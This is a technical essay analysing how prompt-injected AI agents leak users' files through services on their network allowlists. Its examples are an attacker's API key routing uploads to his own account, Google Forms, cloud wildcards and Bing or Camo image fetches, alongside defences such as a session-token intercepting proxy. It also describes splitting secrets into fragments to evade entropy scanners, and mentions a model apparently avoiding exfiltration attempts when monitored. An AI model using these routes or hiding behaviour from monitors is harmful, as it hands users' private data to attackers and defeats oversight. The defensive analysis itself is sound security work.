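Here pᵢ is the proportion of the text made up of character i. API keys look random and typically score between 4.5 and 5.5. The scanner blocks values longer than ten characters that score above 4.0. A four-character fragment is too short to be blocked, and its entropy is at most log₂ 4, or 2, when all four characters differ. The scanner would have to reassemble the fragments to recognise the secret.

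Lan and colleagues tested their defences only on secrets sent whole, with 30 runs for each defence. Neither the entropy scanner nor a filter for words such as "password" and "token" let anything through.

These two results are hard to interpret. The word filter triggered in only 23.3% of runs. Lan and colleagues attribute this partly to the model re-encoding the secret, but a re-encoded secret should have passed the filter and reached the server. With the entropy scanner on, the model made no attempts. They suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when someone is monitoring it, but their description of the scanner includes nothing that would have revealed its presence to the model.

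The experiment used a small model with a minimal system prompt and a secret in plain view, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Claude's improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 suggests the opposite, at least for one company's models.

Their allowlist blocked every attempt, but they had deliberately chosen a server clearly outside it. They therefore tested request 3 in the table above, but not request 2. They warn that real attackers could send data through compromised sites or open redirects on trusted ones.

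Even if the company installs a proxy that can decrypt the traffic, scanning the contents can't distinguish an upload to an attacker's Anthropic account from the agent's normal requests. An agent that runs on Claude already sends the contents of the user's files to api.anthropic.com, because the model has to read them to do its work. The upload contains the same data, and it is a theft because the attacker's account receives it. A scanner that blocked every request with figures from the loan estimate would also block the analysis that the user wanted.

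Lan and colleagues suggest tracking where information came from instead of what it looks like. The system would label everything from a web page as tainted and stop tainted material from determining where the agent sends data. This rule could catch an attacker's API key, because the key comes from an untrusted document. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because everything in the context can influence everything the model writes. Applied strictly, the rule would make almost any action suspect once the agent has read one outside page.

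### Closing the attacker's account

An attacker's own API key identifies his account with the provider, which can suspend the account, delete the stored files and keep whatever records it has of the owner. The victim has much less recourse when the data goes to an anonymous server on the open internet.

When the provider revokes the attacker's API key, later victims benefit most, because every copy of the malicious document that contains the key stops working. The attacker then has to open another account and distribute a new document. Some attackers may decide that this isn't worth the risk of being identified.

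Deleting the file from the attacker's account does little to protect the first victim, because the attacker can read the file and download a copy as soon as it arrives.

The provider also can't respond until it learns of the theft, and the Cowork upload gave Anthropic and the victim little to notice. If a different company runs the approved service, the agent's vendor can't close the attacker's account itself and has to persuade that company to do it.

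Closing accounts is therefore worth doing, but it starts after the data has left and usually depends on someone else noticing.

### From destination filter to capability grant

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic stopped thinking of its allowlist as a "destination filter" and began to treat each entry as a "capability grant" for every function at the host. By approving api.anthropic.com, it had allowed Claude to upload files to any Anthropic account.

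Under the new description, an operator adding a host has to check which of its functions can store or forward data, and which accounts can receive that data. Under the old one, the operator mainly had to check whether the company behind the host was trustworthy. That check would not have stopped the leak, because the file reached an attacker through Anthropic's own host, which Anthropic already trusted.

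In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a closely related problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on his confidential data. The program may do its job correctly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson asked how the customer could confine the program so that it couldn't leak the data.

In one of Lampson's examples, which closely resembles the Files API case, a program writes the customer's data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it later. In the Files API case, the program corresponds to the code that the agent runs, the owner to an attacker who has taken over the agent, and the directory to the attacker's Anthropic account. Lampson also observed that a customer can complain about wrong results when a program works badly, but will generally get no indication of a leak.

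The simplest remedy he considered was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, much as people who run agents reject a sandbox without network access. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it.

Lampson's definition of trust is stricter than the everyday one. The customer must believe that the second program won't leak his data itself or help the confined program leak it. Anthropic's API failed the second condition because it worked as documented, storing a file for whoever owned the key, and this helped the attacker.

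Lampson thought leaks through stored files were fairly easy to stop because the operating system controlled the storage, but an agent's sandbox doesn't control Anthropic's storage. The API is closer to what Lampson called a legitimate channel, one that the program needs for its work. For such channels he proposed a rule called masking, which requires that the customer be able to determine everything the confined program puts into them. For an agent, this would include the credential, so the user or a proxy acting for the user, not the program in the sandbox, would decide which account a request goes to.

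The other precedent concerns a program that acts for more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing records.

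The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. The compiler held some authority from the user and some from the company, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it "serves two masters".

His solution was to use capabilities, in a narrower sense of the word than Anthropic's. Each capability is a token that identifies one object and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company would give it a separate one for the statistics. The user couldn't supply a capability for the billing file because he didn't have one.

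In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and proved that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

Lan and colleagues call the hijacked agent a modern confused deputy, and Podala Narasimha uses the same comparison. One important similarity is that the agent has the user's permission to read his files, and an attacker without that permission gets the agent to use it on the attacker's behalf.

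The comparison fits less well on the receiving side. The attacker is allowed to store files in his own Anthropic account, whereas Tymshare's user had no right to overwrite the billing file. His API key resembles one of Hardy's capabilities, since it both selects the account and authorises the upload. Requiring a valid key for every upload therefore wouldn't stop him. The agent reads with one person's permission and writes with another's, and the sandbox needs some way to keep the two permissions apart. Hardy's account explains how an outsider can use the agent's access. Lampson's masking rule comes closer to a remedy, because it restricts where the data may go.

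Hardy's story also illustrates how an allowlist entry can go wrong without anyone changing it. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct at first. It became wrong, though nobody had edited it, when the company gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Similarly, if an approved service adds a function for uploading or sharing files, every sandbox that allows the host gains that function without any change to the list.

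## Permitted services that can carry data to an outsider

An operator who judges an allowlist entry by everything the host can do has to work out how a request to that host could send data to an outsider. In the uploads to Anthropic's Files API, the attacker's API key directed the files to the attacker's account. Other services let a request specify an outside recipient in other ways.

| What names the outsider | Example | Where it appears in the request | Can an ordinary proxy read it? |
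| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A credential | An attacker's npm token | Header | No |
| A subdomain | An attacker's storage under \*.amazonaws.com | Hostname | Yes |
| An identifier | The ID of an attacker's Google Form | Path, query string or body | No |
| A second address | An image on an attacker's server, which Bing retrieves | Query string or body | No |

The query string is the part of a web address after the question mark, where programs put search terms and other parameters.

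Many of the known cases happened in web browsers, not in sandboxes. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the hosts the page may load material from or send data to. The browser blocks requests to any others. A CSP works much like an egress allowlist and fails in similar ways.

### Credentials

Coding agents often have registry.npmjs.org on their allowlists because they install JavaScript packages from it. PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can also publish packages on npm. An attacker could therefore have an agent put the user's files in a package and publish it with the attacker's token, so the sandbox wouldn't need an npm token of its own. PromptArmor describes this as a risk but doesn't report a case of it.

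On GitHub, an attacker can supply both the token and the path of the repository that receives the data. He could also have the agent create a gist (a page for sharing files or code snippets) in his account. Some leaks through GitHub, such as posting data in a public issue, don't need the attacker's token.

Ordinary malware also uses credentials that don't belong to the victim. *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists a malicious program called InvisibleFerret that uploaded stolen data through the API of the messaging service Telegram. It used a token for a bot, an automated Telegram account, so the thieves didn't need access to any Telegram account belonging to the victim.

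### Subdomains under a wildcard

A wildcard entry approves every hostname with a particular ending. This is risky on cloud platforms because they give customers their own hostnames. A developer who wants the agent to reach one storage area on Amazon's S3 service may add \*.amazonaws.com to the allowlist. That entry also approves the storage of every other S3 customer, including any attacker who opens an account.

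PromptArmor gives the same warning about two wildcards for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. An attacker can rent file storage under \*.blob.core.windows.net, or a virtual machine with a name of their choice under \*.cloudapp.azure.com. Allowing the second wildcard lets the agent connect to a server that the attacker runs, which an allowlist should prevent.

Zenity Labs found a related weakness in ChatGPT, which displayed images from web addresses in its answers. When an app loads an image, it sends the image's address to the host, and that address can include stolen data. To prevent such leaks, OpenAI checked each address before ChatGPT displayed the image. The check rejected a test server that Zenity tried, but it accepted images in Azure's file storage. The owner of such storage can have Azure log each request for an image, so an attacker could read the data in his own log without letting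 anyone upload a file.

Google made a similar mistake with its own domain. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack on Google's chatbot that sent data out through image addresses. Google's CSP allowed images only from \*.google.com, but that wildcard included script.google.com, where anyone can run a small program that receives requests. Google said it had fixed the problem. Operators who write wildcards for other companies' domains risk the same mistake, since even Google overlooked one of its own products.

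This is the easiest of the four routes to close. PromptArmor advises operators to approve the exact hostname the agent needs. An ordinary proxy can enforce this because it can read the hostname.

### Identifiers in the address or the body

Allowing only an exact hostname doesn't prevent leaks if many customers share it. Anyone with a Google account can make an online questionnaire with Google Forms. Every form is at docs.google.com, and an identifier in the path determines whose form receives the answers.

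PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how an attacker could use a form to steal email from Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. The user asked the assistant to summarise recent messages, one of which contained the attacker's instructions. The assistant's reply included an image whose address was a link that submitted the attacker's form, with text from the user's other emails filled in as the answers. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form.

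The user didn't have to open the malicious email or click anything. In one answer, PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, it took parts of more than 40 emails at once.

Superhuman's content security policy (CSP) would have blocked an image from an unknown server, but it allowed docs.google.com. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) calls this rule the root cause and notes that Google Forms stores data sent in a GET request. OpenAI lets Codex users limit an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, but that wouldn't stop this kind of leak if docs.google.com were on the allowlist. The attacker also doesn't need to give the agent an API key, so a credential check wouldn't detect the leak.

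PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first full fix a day later.

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the same trick working on a version of OpenAI's Codex that also handles everyday office work. A user asked Codex to sort his email, and a malicious message made it send other emails to an attacker's Google Form. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026, more than three months after publishing the Superhuman case, and OpenAI has since fixed it. PromptArmor doesn't mention an allowlist of image hosts in Codex, so the case shows that Google Forms is a convenient place to collect stolen data, but it doesn't show that a second allowlist failed.

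### Services that fetch an address for someone else

In a server-side fetch, a service retrieves the content at a web address named in a request. The service connects to that address from its own servers, so the allowlist that approved the agent's connection to the service doesn't apply.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The victim had to click one link. Copilot's CSP blocked the page from contacting the attacker's server but allowed \*.bing.com. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, can search for pictures similar to one the user specifies. Its servers fetch that picture to analyse it, as Varonis explains in a text that the Cloud Security Alliance republished. The attack put an image into Copilot's page that made the victim's browser send Bing a search for a picture on the attacker's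 server. The picture's address included the title of a stolen email, and the attacker's server recorded the address when Bing requested it.

GitHub's image proxy, Camo, provided a similar route in 2025. Camo retrieves outside images so that a reader's browser doesn't have to contact unknown servers. It accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, which should prevent anyone from adding stolen data to an address. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that still made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak secrets and source code from private repositories. According to Dataconomy, the attacker obtained a signed address for each character beforehand. The browser then requested the images in an order that spelled out the stolen text, so Copilot didn't have to change any of the addresses.

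GitHub fixed this by no longer displaying images in Copilot Chat. That protects Copilot's users, but it doesn't change what a sandbox can do if its allowlist includes Camo's hostname. Both attacks ran in browsers, and neither Varonis nor Legit Security tested one from a sandbox. The principle is the same there, because connections that start on Bing's or GitHub's servers don't pass through the sandbox's proxy.

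### The same problem in browsers before AI agents

Website operators learned about the limits of domain lists well before AI agents were common. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016), a study by Google researchers, examined how well the Content Security Policies of 1,680,867 hosts prevented cross-site scripting, an attack in which a malicious script runs inside a trusted web page. Many hosts used identical policies, which left 26,011 distinct ones.

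"CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!" reports that an attacker could bypass 94.72% of the distinct Content Security Policies (CSPs) it examined. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective, and 99.34% of hosts with a CSP had a policy that gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

These figures exaggerate the weakness of domain lists, because many policies had simpler faults. In 90.63% of the policies, the site's operator had allowed scripts written directly into the page or scripts from any host, so an attacker had no need to misuse an approved domain. The remaining 9.37% were stricter and are more relevant here. At least 51.05% of those could still be bypassed through subtle configuration errors or unsafe functions on approved hosts.

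Weichselbaum and colleagues also found at least one unsafe function on 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often approved as sources of scripts. Some of these functions returned a script containing whatever command the caller had put in the request, so an attacker could run his own commands without controlling the domain. Of the distinct policies, 75.81% had a list of script sources that allowed a bypass.

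The study concluded that maintaining a secure list for a complex application isn't feasible in practice. It recommended giving each legitimate script a random, single-use value, so that the browser would check the script instead of its host. The study measured whether attackers could run scripts, not whether they could send data out, so its percentages don't apply to agents. But it shows how often a reputable host has a function that the person who approved the host didn't consider.

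HUMAN Security's *Exfiltrating User's Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP* (2020) showed that an approved host could also receive stolen data. Google Analytics measures visits to websites. Each customer has an account ID, which the website includes in the query string when it reports a visit. CSP ignores query strings when it compares an address with its list of allowed addresses, so a site that allows Google Analytics for its own account allows it for every account, including an attacker's.

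HUMAN Security demonstrated this on Twitter's login page, whose content security policy (CSP) allowed Google Analytics. A short script sent the username and password to the researchers' own Analytics account, disguised as the name of a visited page. The article estimates that 210,000 of the three million most popular domains used CSP, and that 17,000 of those (8%) had the same weakness because they allowed Google Analytics.

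Criminals were already using the method. Sansec's *Digital skimmer runs entirely on Google, defeats CSP* (2020) describes a campaign that the company had tracked since 17 March of that year. The criminals had added malicious code to several dozen online shops, which copied customers' card details and sent them to the criminals' Google Analytics account, where they could retrieve them. Paganini's *Crooks leverage Google Analytics in web skimming attacks* (2020) reports that the security company Kaspersky had found about two dozen infected sites. According to TechBeacon, Google said it had suspended the accounts as soon as it learned of the thefts.

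Unlike the demonstrations with AI agents, this campaign had real victims. It also shows that this kind of leak doesn't require a language model. The criminals in 2020 had to get code into the shop's web page, whereas someone attacking an agent only has to get the agent to read their instructions.

HUMAN Security suggested that services put the customer's ID in the hostname or the path, where a CSP could check it. Operators could then approve only their own account. Each service would have to redesign its addresses.

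### How MITRE ATT&CK classifies the leak

MITRE ATT&CK sorts attackers' methods into numbered techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. Its technique T1567, Exfiltration Over Web Service, covers thefts that use a legitimate outside service. The entry notes that computers on the victim's network may already communicate with such a service, and that firewall rules may already permit the traffic. MITRE ATT&CK divides the technique into four kinds:

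- exfiltration to a code repository, with GitHub's API as the example
- exfiltration to cloud storage
- exfiltration to text storage sites such as Pastebin
- exfiltration over a webhook, an address at which a service such as Slack or Discord accepts automatic messages

These categories describe the type of service, not how a request identifies the outsider. The Anthropic uploads better match a separate technique, T1537. MITRE ATT&CK's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) defines it as moving data to another account that the attacker controls on the same service. It warns that defenders who watch for large transfers out of the cloud may miss transfers between two customers of the same provider.

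For T1567, MITRE suggests a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services, but this doesn't help if the operator has authorised the service. Its advice for T1537 is more useful because it concerns who receives the data. That advice includes restricting transfers to untrusted private networks in the cloud and turning off sharing with outsiders.

MITRE's advice on detection is hard to apply to coding agents. One warning sign for T1567 is a command-line tool or Python script that reads many files and then makes unusually large uploads over HTTPS. A coding agent routinely reads many files and sends much of what it reads to its model.

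### PromptArmor's questions applied to a developer allowlist

PromptArmor's guide, published in May 2026, proposes four questions for an operator who is worried about exfiltration. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Does the service give users their own web addresses, which they can monitor?
2. Does it have an API through which an agent could submit content with an attacker's API key?
3. Could an agent submit content to a location on the service that an attacker controls?
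4. Does an untrusted party control the domain itself?

The first three correspond to subdomains, credentials and identifiers. None of them asks directly about server-side fetches, so the Bing and Camo attacks suggest adding another:

5. Will the service retrieve an address that the caller supplies?

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic list of domains to apply these questions to. The study tested how well coding agents work under the kinds of security restrictions that companies commonly impose. Its strictest policy includes a fixed allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code in the cloud. The study didn't assess whether these domains could leak data.

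The table applies the five questions to eight of the entries.

| Entry | Use to a coding agent | Yes to question | What could name the outsider | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| api.anthropic.com | Runs the model | 2 | API key | Demonstrated with Claude in 2025 and 2026 |
| registry.npmjs.org | JavaScript packages | 2, 3 | Publishing token | Known risk, no reported case |
| api.github.com | Code and proposed changes | 2, 3 | Token, repository in the path | MITRE's example of a code repository API |
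| \*.amazonaws.com | Files and cloud services | 1, 2 | Subdomain, credential | Known risk; ChatGPT case used the Azure equivalent |
| \*.googleapis.com | Google's APIs | 2, 3 | Token, identifier | Inferred from how the services work |
| \*.sentry.io | Error reports | Probably 2, 3 | Project key or identifier | Inferred from the Google Analytics thefts |
| camo.githubusercontent.com | Images on GitHub pages | 5 | Signed address of an outside image | Demonstrated in a browser in 2025 |
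| archive.ubuntu.com | Linux packages | None apparent | None apparent | None |

Seven of the eight entries have a possible route to an outsider. That proportion doesn't apply to the whole list, because this selection favours services with known risks. Many of the other entries are download sites or documentation pages like the last row. The table describes only the hosts, so it doesn't show controls an operator may have added to block a route.

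Question 4 doesn't rule out any of the eight domains in the table. Well-known organisations run them all, so an operator who checked only their reputation would approve every one.

The list omits docs.google.com and \*.blob.core.windows.net, which rules out the Google Form and Azure storage routes described above. But \*.googleapis.com covers the APIs that programs use to write to Google Drive and Google Docs, so an attacker with his own Google token could still receive files.

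PromptArmor also warns that an attacker can publish text on GitHub for a hijacked agent to fetch as its next instructions. Even a host that only serves downloads can therefore help an attacker, who would still need another way to get the data out.

### The cost of removing these services

If an operator removed every entry with a "yes" in the table, an agent that runs on Claude would be secure but useless, because it could not reach its model. A coding agent would also lose npm and GitHub.

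Davidovich and colleagues provide some evidence on how much network restrictions limit agents. They tested twelve agents on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The standard solutions to 36 of these tasks needed the network. Those solutions used 30 domains, and only nine were on the list of allowed domains. The researchers deliberately didn't add the other 21.

Even so, the network restriction alone made only one task impossible, because that task needed a specific file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. For everything else, an agent could find an equivalent on the list of allowed domains.

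On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the agents' average success rate fell from 72.5% with no restrictions to 65.1% under the strictest policy. Most of this drop came from removing the agents' administrator rights, which alone lowered the rate to 66.9%. The strictest policy added the allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and tighter limits on privileges, which together lowered it by another 1.8 percentage points.

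Network restrictions can affect more than an agent's success rate. In trials where an agent ran into the restriction, the proxy refused an average of 10.5 requests. Agents often kept trying blocked sites or built a replacement for what they couldn't download. The researchers ran one model 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy, and its median cost per run roughly tripled under the policy.

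These results support using a long allowlist instead of unrestricted access, but they don't show that an agent could do without shared services. The 205 domains include several that PromptArmor warns about, such as GitHub and \*.amazonaws.com, and some of the researchers' own solutions depended on these two. One solution downloaded an AI model from storage under \*.amazonaws.com, another took protein structures from an archive there, and several others used files on GitHub. Some of the tasks might have been impossible without these hosts.

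Terminal-Bench may also understate how much agents need network access, because its tasks end inside the test environment. A company's coding agent usually has to send its work elsewhere, often to GitHub.

The objection therefore justifies keeping the services an agent needs, but not the whole list. An agent that fixes a failing test can probably do without \*.sentry.io and Camo. If it needs a file from one storage area on Amazon, the operator can approve that area's hostname instead of the wildcard. These changes remove several routes with little disruption, but they can't remove the risk from the model's API, npm or GitHub, because the agent's legitimate requests and the attacker's go to the same hostname.

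## A proxy that accepts only the session's own token

An agent's normal request and an attacker's upload can both go to api.anthropic.com, but they carry different API keys. A proxy that could read the key could forward the first and refuse the second. HTTPS encrypts the key, so this requires an intercepting proxy, which decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before forwarding it.

### How a proxy reads encrypted requests

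Before a program sends a request over HTTPS, it checks that a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed the server's certificate. Most programs take their list of trusted CAs from the operating system's trust store. A stranger's proxy can't pretend to be api.anthropic.com, because no CA on that list would issue the stranger a certificate for that domain.

The operator controls the sandbox's trust store and can install the certificate of a private CA created for the proxy. Programs in the sandbox then accept any certificate the proxy signs with that CA. An HTTPS request goes through these steps.

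1. The program asks the proxy for a connection to api.anthropic.com, and the proxy looks for that name on the allowlist, as an ordinary proxy would.
2. The proxy creates its own certificate for api.anthropic.com, signs it with the private CA and presents it to the program.
3. The program finds the CA in the trust store, accepts the certificate and agrees on encryption keys with the proxy.
4. The program encrypts its request and sends it. The proxy decrypts it and can read the method, path, headers and body.
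5. If the request passes inspection, the proxy opens a separate encrypted connection to the real server, checks the server's genuine certificate and sends the request on.

Sandbox software offers TLS interception for several purposes. According to microsandbox's *TLS interception*, for example, it lets operators write rules for full web addresses as well as hostnames.

The proxy also has to block any connection it can't read. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, runs over UDP instead of the TCP connections that these proxies usually handle. In its guide, the sandbox provider Freestyle therefore tells operators to reject UDP traffic on port 443, which makes programs fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can inspect.

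### Comparing the credential with the session's token

Once the proxy can read requests, it needs something to compare the credential with. The operator issues a session token, a short-lived credential for one sandbox session that belongs to the user's account, and gives the proxy a copy. The check is short:

```
on each request to api.anthropic.com:
    credentials = every value found in any place
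                  where the service accepts a credential
    if credentials is empty:
        reject
    if any value in credentials differs from session_token:
        reject
    forward the request
```

The proxy needs to check every place a request can carry credentials, because many services accept them in more than one. Anthropic's API takes an API key in the x-api-key header, while software that a user has logged into commonly sends a token in the Authorization header. Other services also read cookies or the query string. If the proxy checked only one header, a request could carry the session token there and the attacker's key somewhere else. The file would then go to the account whose credential the service used.

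The proxy also rejects requests in which it finds no credential, because they would either fail at the service or contain a credential somewhere the proxy doesn't check.

With this check in place, request 1 in the earlier example of three uploads of the same loan estimate now carries the session token instead of the user's own API key.

| Request | Credential | Host on the allowlist? | Matches the session token? | Result |
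| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The session token | Yes | Yes | The file goes to the user's account |
| 2 | The attacker's key | Yes | No | The proxy rejects it |
| 3 | None needed | No | Not checked | The proxy rejects it |

If request 1 had kept the user's ordinary API key, the proxy would have rejected it too, even though the file would have gone to the right person. The rule is stricter than necessary, but it lets the proxy simply compare two strings instead of looking up which account a key belongs to.

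In the earlier formula for the recipient, only the path can still vary once a request passes the check:

> recipient(request) = r(api.anthropic.com, path, session token)

The path of a Files API request selects an operation, not an account, so if the proxy accepts only the session's own token, the user's account is the only possible recipient. This comes close to applying Lampson's masking rule. An attacker could still persuade Claude to follow every instruction in a malicious document, but request 2 would fail.

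### Anthropic's repair in Cowork

Anthropic says it added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the company's API and passes only requests with the VM's own session token.

The proxy also blocks headers that would enable server-side fetch, though Anthropic doesn't name them. The token check can't stop a leak through server-side fetch, because the request would carry the session's own token and the data could leave in the address that Anthropic's servers fetched. Blocking headers can help because some functions of Anthropic's API work only if the request includes a particular header. A function that a caller could trigger from the request body alone would need a separate rule.

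Checking the key on Anthropic's servers might seem simpler, since they already look up every key to find the account. But the attacker's key is valid, and it belongs to a real customer who is allowed to upload files. Anthropic explains that its servers can't tell a request from Cowork from one sent by any other API client. The servers can see whose key it is, but not whose computer the file came from. The VM can make the comparison because it has the token for its own session. (A proxy could also add a header that tells the service which accounts to permit, which is how some other services handle the problem.)

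This is a persuasive argument against relying on the servers alone for the check, but it doesn't follow that the check must run inside the VM. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in their computer's keychain and gives the VM a separate token, so software on the computer but outside the VM could presumably make the same comparison.

#### What Pluto Security found

Pluto Security reverse-engineered Cowork on a Mac in March 2026. The company read the log files and the desktop app's source code, examined the VM's disk image and followed sessions from start to finish.

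Pluto found that Cowork creates a new CA each time the VM starts. The CA's private key stays in memory, and Cowork installs the certificate in the VM's trust store. Pluto then looked at the certificates that programs inside the VM received from different hosts:

| Host | Who signed the certificate | Can the proxy read the request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| api.anthropic.com | "Coworkd MITM CA (Ephemeral)" | Yes |
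| github.com | Sectigo, a public authority | No |
| pypi.org | GlobalSign, a public authority | No |
| registry.npmjs.org | Google Trust Services, a public authority | No |

MITM stands for "man in the middle", someone who intercepts a connection between two others. For GitHub, PyPI and npm, the proxy checks the hostname and passes the encrypted traffic through unread.

The fix therefore covers only Anthropic's API. The proxy could not detect an attacker's own npm or GitHub token. PromptArmor had already warned that an attacker could publish stolen files to npm this way, and nothing in Pluto's findings suggests that Cowork would stop it if the allowlist includes the npm registry.

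Pluto's findings confirm the interception, but its article doesn't mention a comparison of tokens. Slight evidence of one appears in a comment on simonw's *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026), a description of Cowork's VM that Claude wrote at simonw's request. The commenter, tfriedel, had examined the Windows version and quoted a log message, "OAuth token approved with MITM proxy". An OAuth token is a credential that an app receives when a user logs in. The comment dates from February 2026, so some form of token check may have been running within a month of PromptArmor's demonstration. Neither Pluto nor tfriedel reports repeating PromptArmor's upload to see whether it now fails, so we still have only Anthropic's word that it does.

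#### Whether the proxy runs inside the VM

Pluto Security says the intercepting proxy runs on the host (the user's Mac), but Anthropic says it runs inside the VM. Most of the evidence supports Anthropic, including some of Pluto's own. The CA is named after coworkd, which Pluto identifies as the main service inside the VM, and Pluto learned about the CA from coworkd's log. The commenter tfriedel also places the proxy inside the VM.

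The word "host" may explain the disagreement. simonw's report describes a second, smaller sandbox inside the VM, where Claude's commands run. Programs there send their traffic to two local ports, 3128 and 1080, and forwarders pass it through Unix sockets to "the host". Unix sockets ordinarily connect processes under the same operating system, so this host would be the VM. Pluto found the same two ports and also says they lead to the host, but it could have taken "host" to mean the Mac.

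This explanation is likely but not certain. A language model wrote much of the evidence in simonw's report, and another commenter pointed out that the report's diagram shows the smaller sandbox around the VM instead of inside it. Pluto also describes a separate proxy on the Mac that enforces the domain allowlist, so there may be proxies in both places.

The token check's location matters if an attacker gains full control of the VM. Anthropic says that two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms would still work against an agent with root access, the highest level of privilege, because they are enforced from outside the VM. Such an agent might be able to disable a token check inside the VM, and a proxy on the Mac that tested only the hostname would then let the attacker's upload through.

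An attacker would need another flaw to get that far. According to simonw's report, Claude's commands run as a user without special privileges, and Pluto found that they can't open their own network connections. But Pluto also found no firewall rules inside the VM, and coworkd runs as root with several of Linux's optional protections turned off. Pluto concludes that the real security boundary is the VM. That design is sensible for protecting the user's computer, but a check on outgoing credentials would be safer outside the VM.

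### What the session token must be

Anthropic describes Cowork's token as specific to one session, limited in what it permits, and revocable without affecting the user's own credentials.

The token must belong to one session so that the proxy can reject credentials from every other session. If the proxy accepted any token that Anthropic had issued to a Cowork VM, an attacker could start Cowork on his own computer and copy its token into the malicious document in place of an API key. The proxy would accept the token, and the file would go to the attacker.

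Limiting the token reduces the harm if someone steals it. A token that lets an agent call the model and store its working files doesn't need permission to change billing details or create new API keys. If the operator suspects theft, revoking the token ends one session and leaves the user logged in elsewhere.

The check doesn't depend on the session's token being secret. A program in the sandbox can probably read the token, since the VM needs it to make requests. But if an attacker makes the agent upload a file with that token, the file only goes to the user's own account. To get the file into the attacker's account, the proxy would have to accept a different credential, and knowing the session's token doesn't help with that.

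If the agent's code could replace the proxy's copy of the token with the attacker's key, request 2 would pass the check. The copy therefore has to be stored where the agent can't change it, and preferably where the agent can't access it at all.

A readable token creates a different risk. Someone who got it out of the sandbox, perhaps through one of the hosts that the proxy doesn't decrypt, could try to use it from another computer to reach the user's account. Those requests wouldn't go through the comparison inside the VM. Giving the token a short lifetime reduces this risk, as does having the service accept it only from the sandbox it was meant for.

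### A token tied to one container

Pluto Security found this kind of restriction in Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs customers' agents in containers in Anthropic's cloud. In April 2026, Pluto started an agent in the public beta and had it run commands inside its container.

All outgoing traffic went through a proxy that required a token, which was stored in the container's environment variables, where any process could read it. It was a JSON Web Token (JWT), which consists of readable statements followed by a digital signature that becomes invalid if the statements are changed. The token contained the customer's organisation ID, identifiers for the session and the container, and the full list of hosts that the container could contact. It expired four hours after it was issued.

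Pluto had allowed only api.github.com, but the token listed six more hosts:

- api.anthropic.com
- api-staging.anthropic.com
- statsig.anthropic.com
- statsig.com
- sentry.io
- artifactory.infra.ant.dev

Anthropic had added these hosts without showing them in the settings that its API returned to Pluto. Pluto accepts that the platform probably needs hosts like these for error reports and other housekeeping. But a customer who had left api.anthropic.com off the list to prevent the Files API leak would have had that host allowed anyway. A hijacked agent could also read the token to learn exactly which hosts it could try. Pluto suggests replacing it with an opaque token, a random string that the proxy can look up but the agent can't interpret.

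Pluto then tried the token from a second container, and the proxy refused it with a 403 error. This was slightly surprising, because the token set a feature called "container binding" to false. Pluto thinks that the proxy compares the token with the network identity of the container that sends it, and that container binding is a stricter version of this check that Anthropic hasn't turned on.

Unlike Cowork's session token, this token identifies the container to the proxy. An API key inside the request identifies an account to Anthropic's API, so a container could present the correct token to the proxy and still send the attacker's key to the API.

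| | Cowork on a Mac, March 2026 | Managed Agents, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic that the proxy decrypts | api.anthropic.com only | Everything |
| Certificate authority | New each time the VM starts | Apparently longer-lived |
| Purpose of the token | Access to Anthropic's API | Access to the proxy |
| Attacker's API key | Rejected, according to Anthropic | No test reported |

The proxy for Managed Agents could reject an API key from another account, because it can read every request and identify which customer's container sent it. Pluto confirmed that programs couldn't bypass the proxy, since the container has no DNS of its own and a firewall drops direct connections. But Pluto doesn't report sending someone else's API key through the proxy, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic checks that a key belongs to the customer whose container sent it.

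The check would help only customers who restrict their agents' network access. By default, a managed agent can contact the whole internet, so an attacker could have it send the data to his own server.

### An experiment on letting the session choose

The proxy's check prevents the agent from choosing the account, because the session has already determined it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) tested the same idea in a different setting, where the danger was that an agent would read the wrong customer's data.

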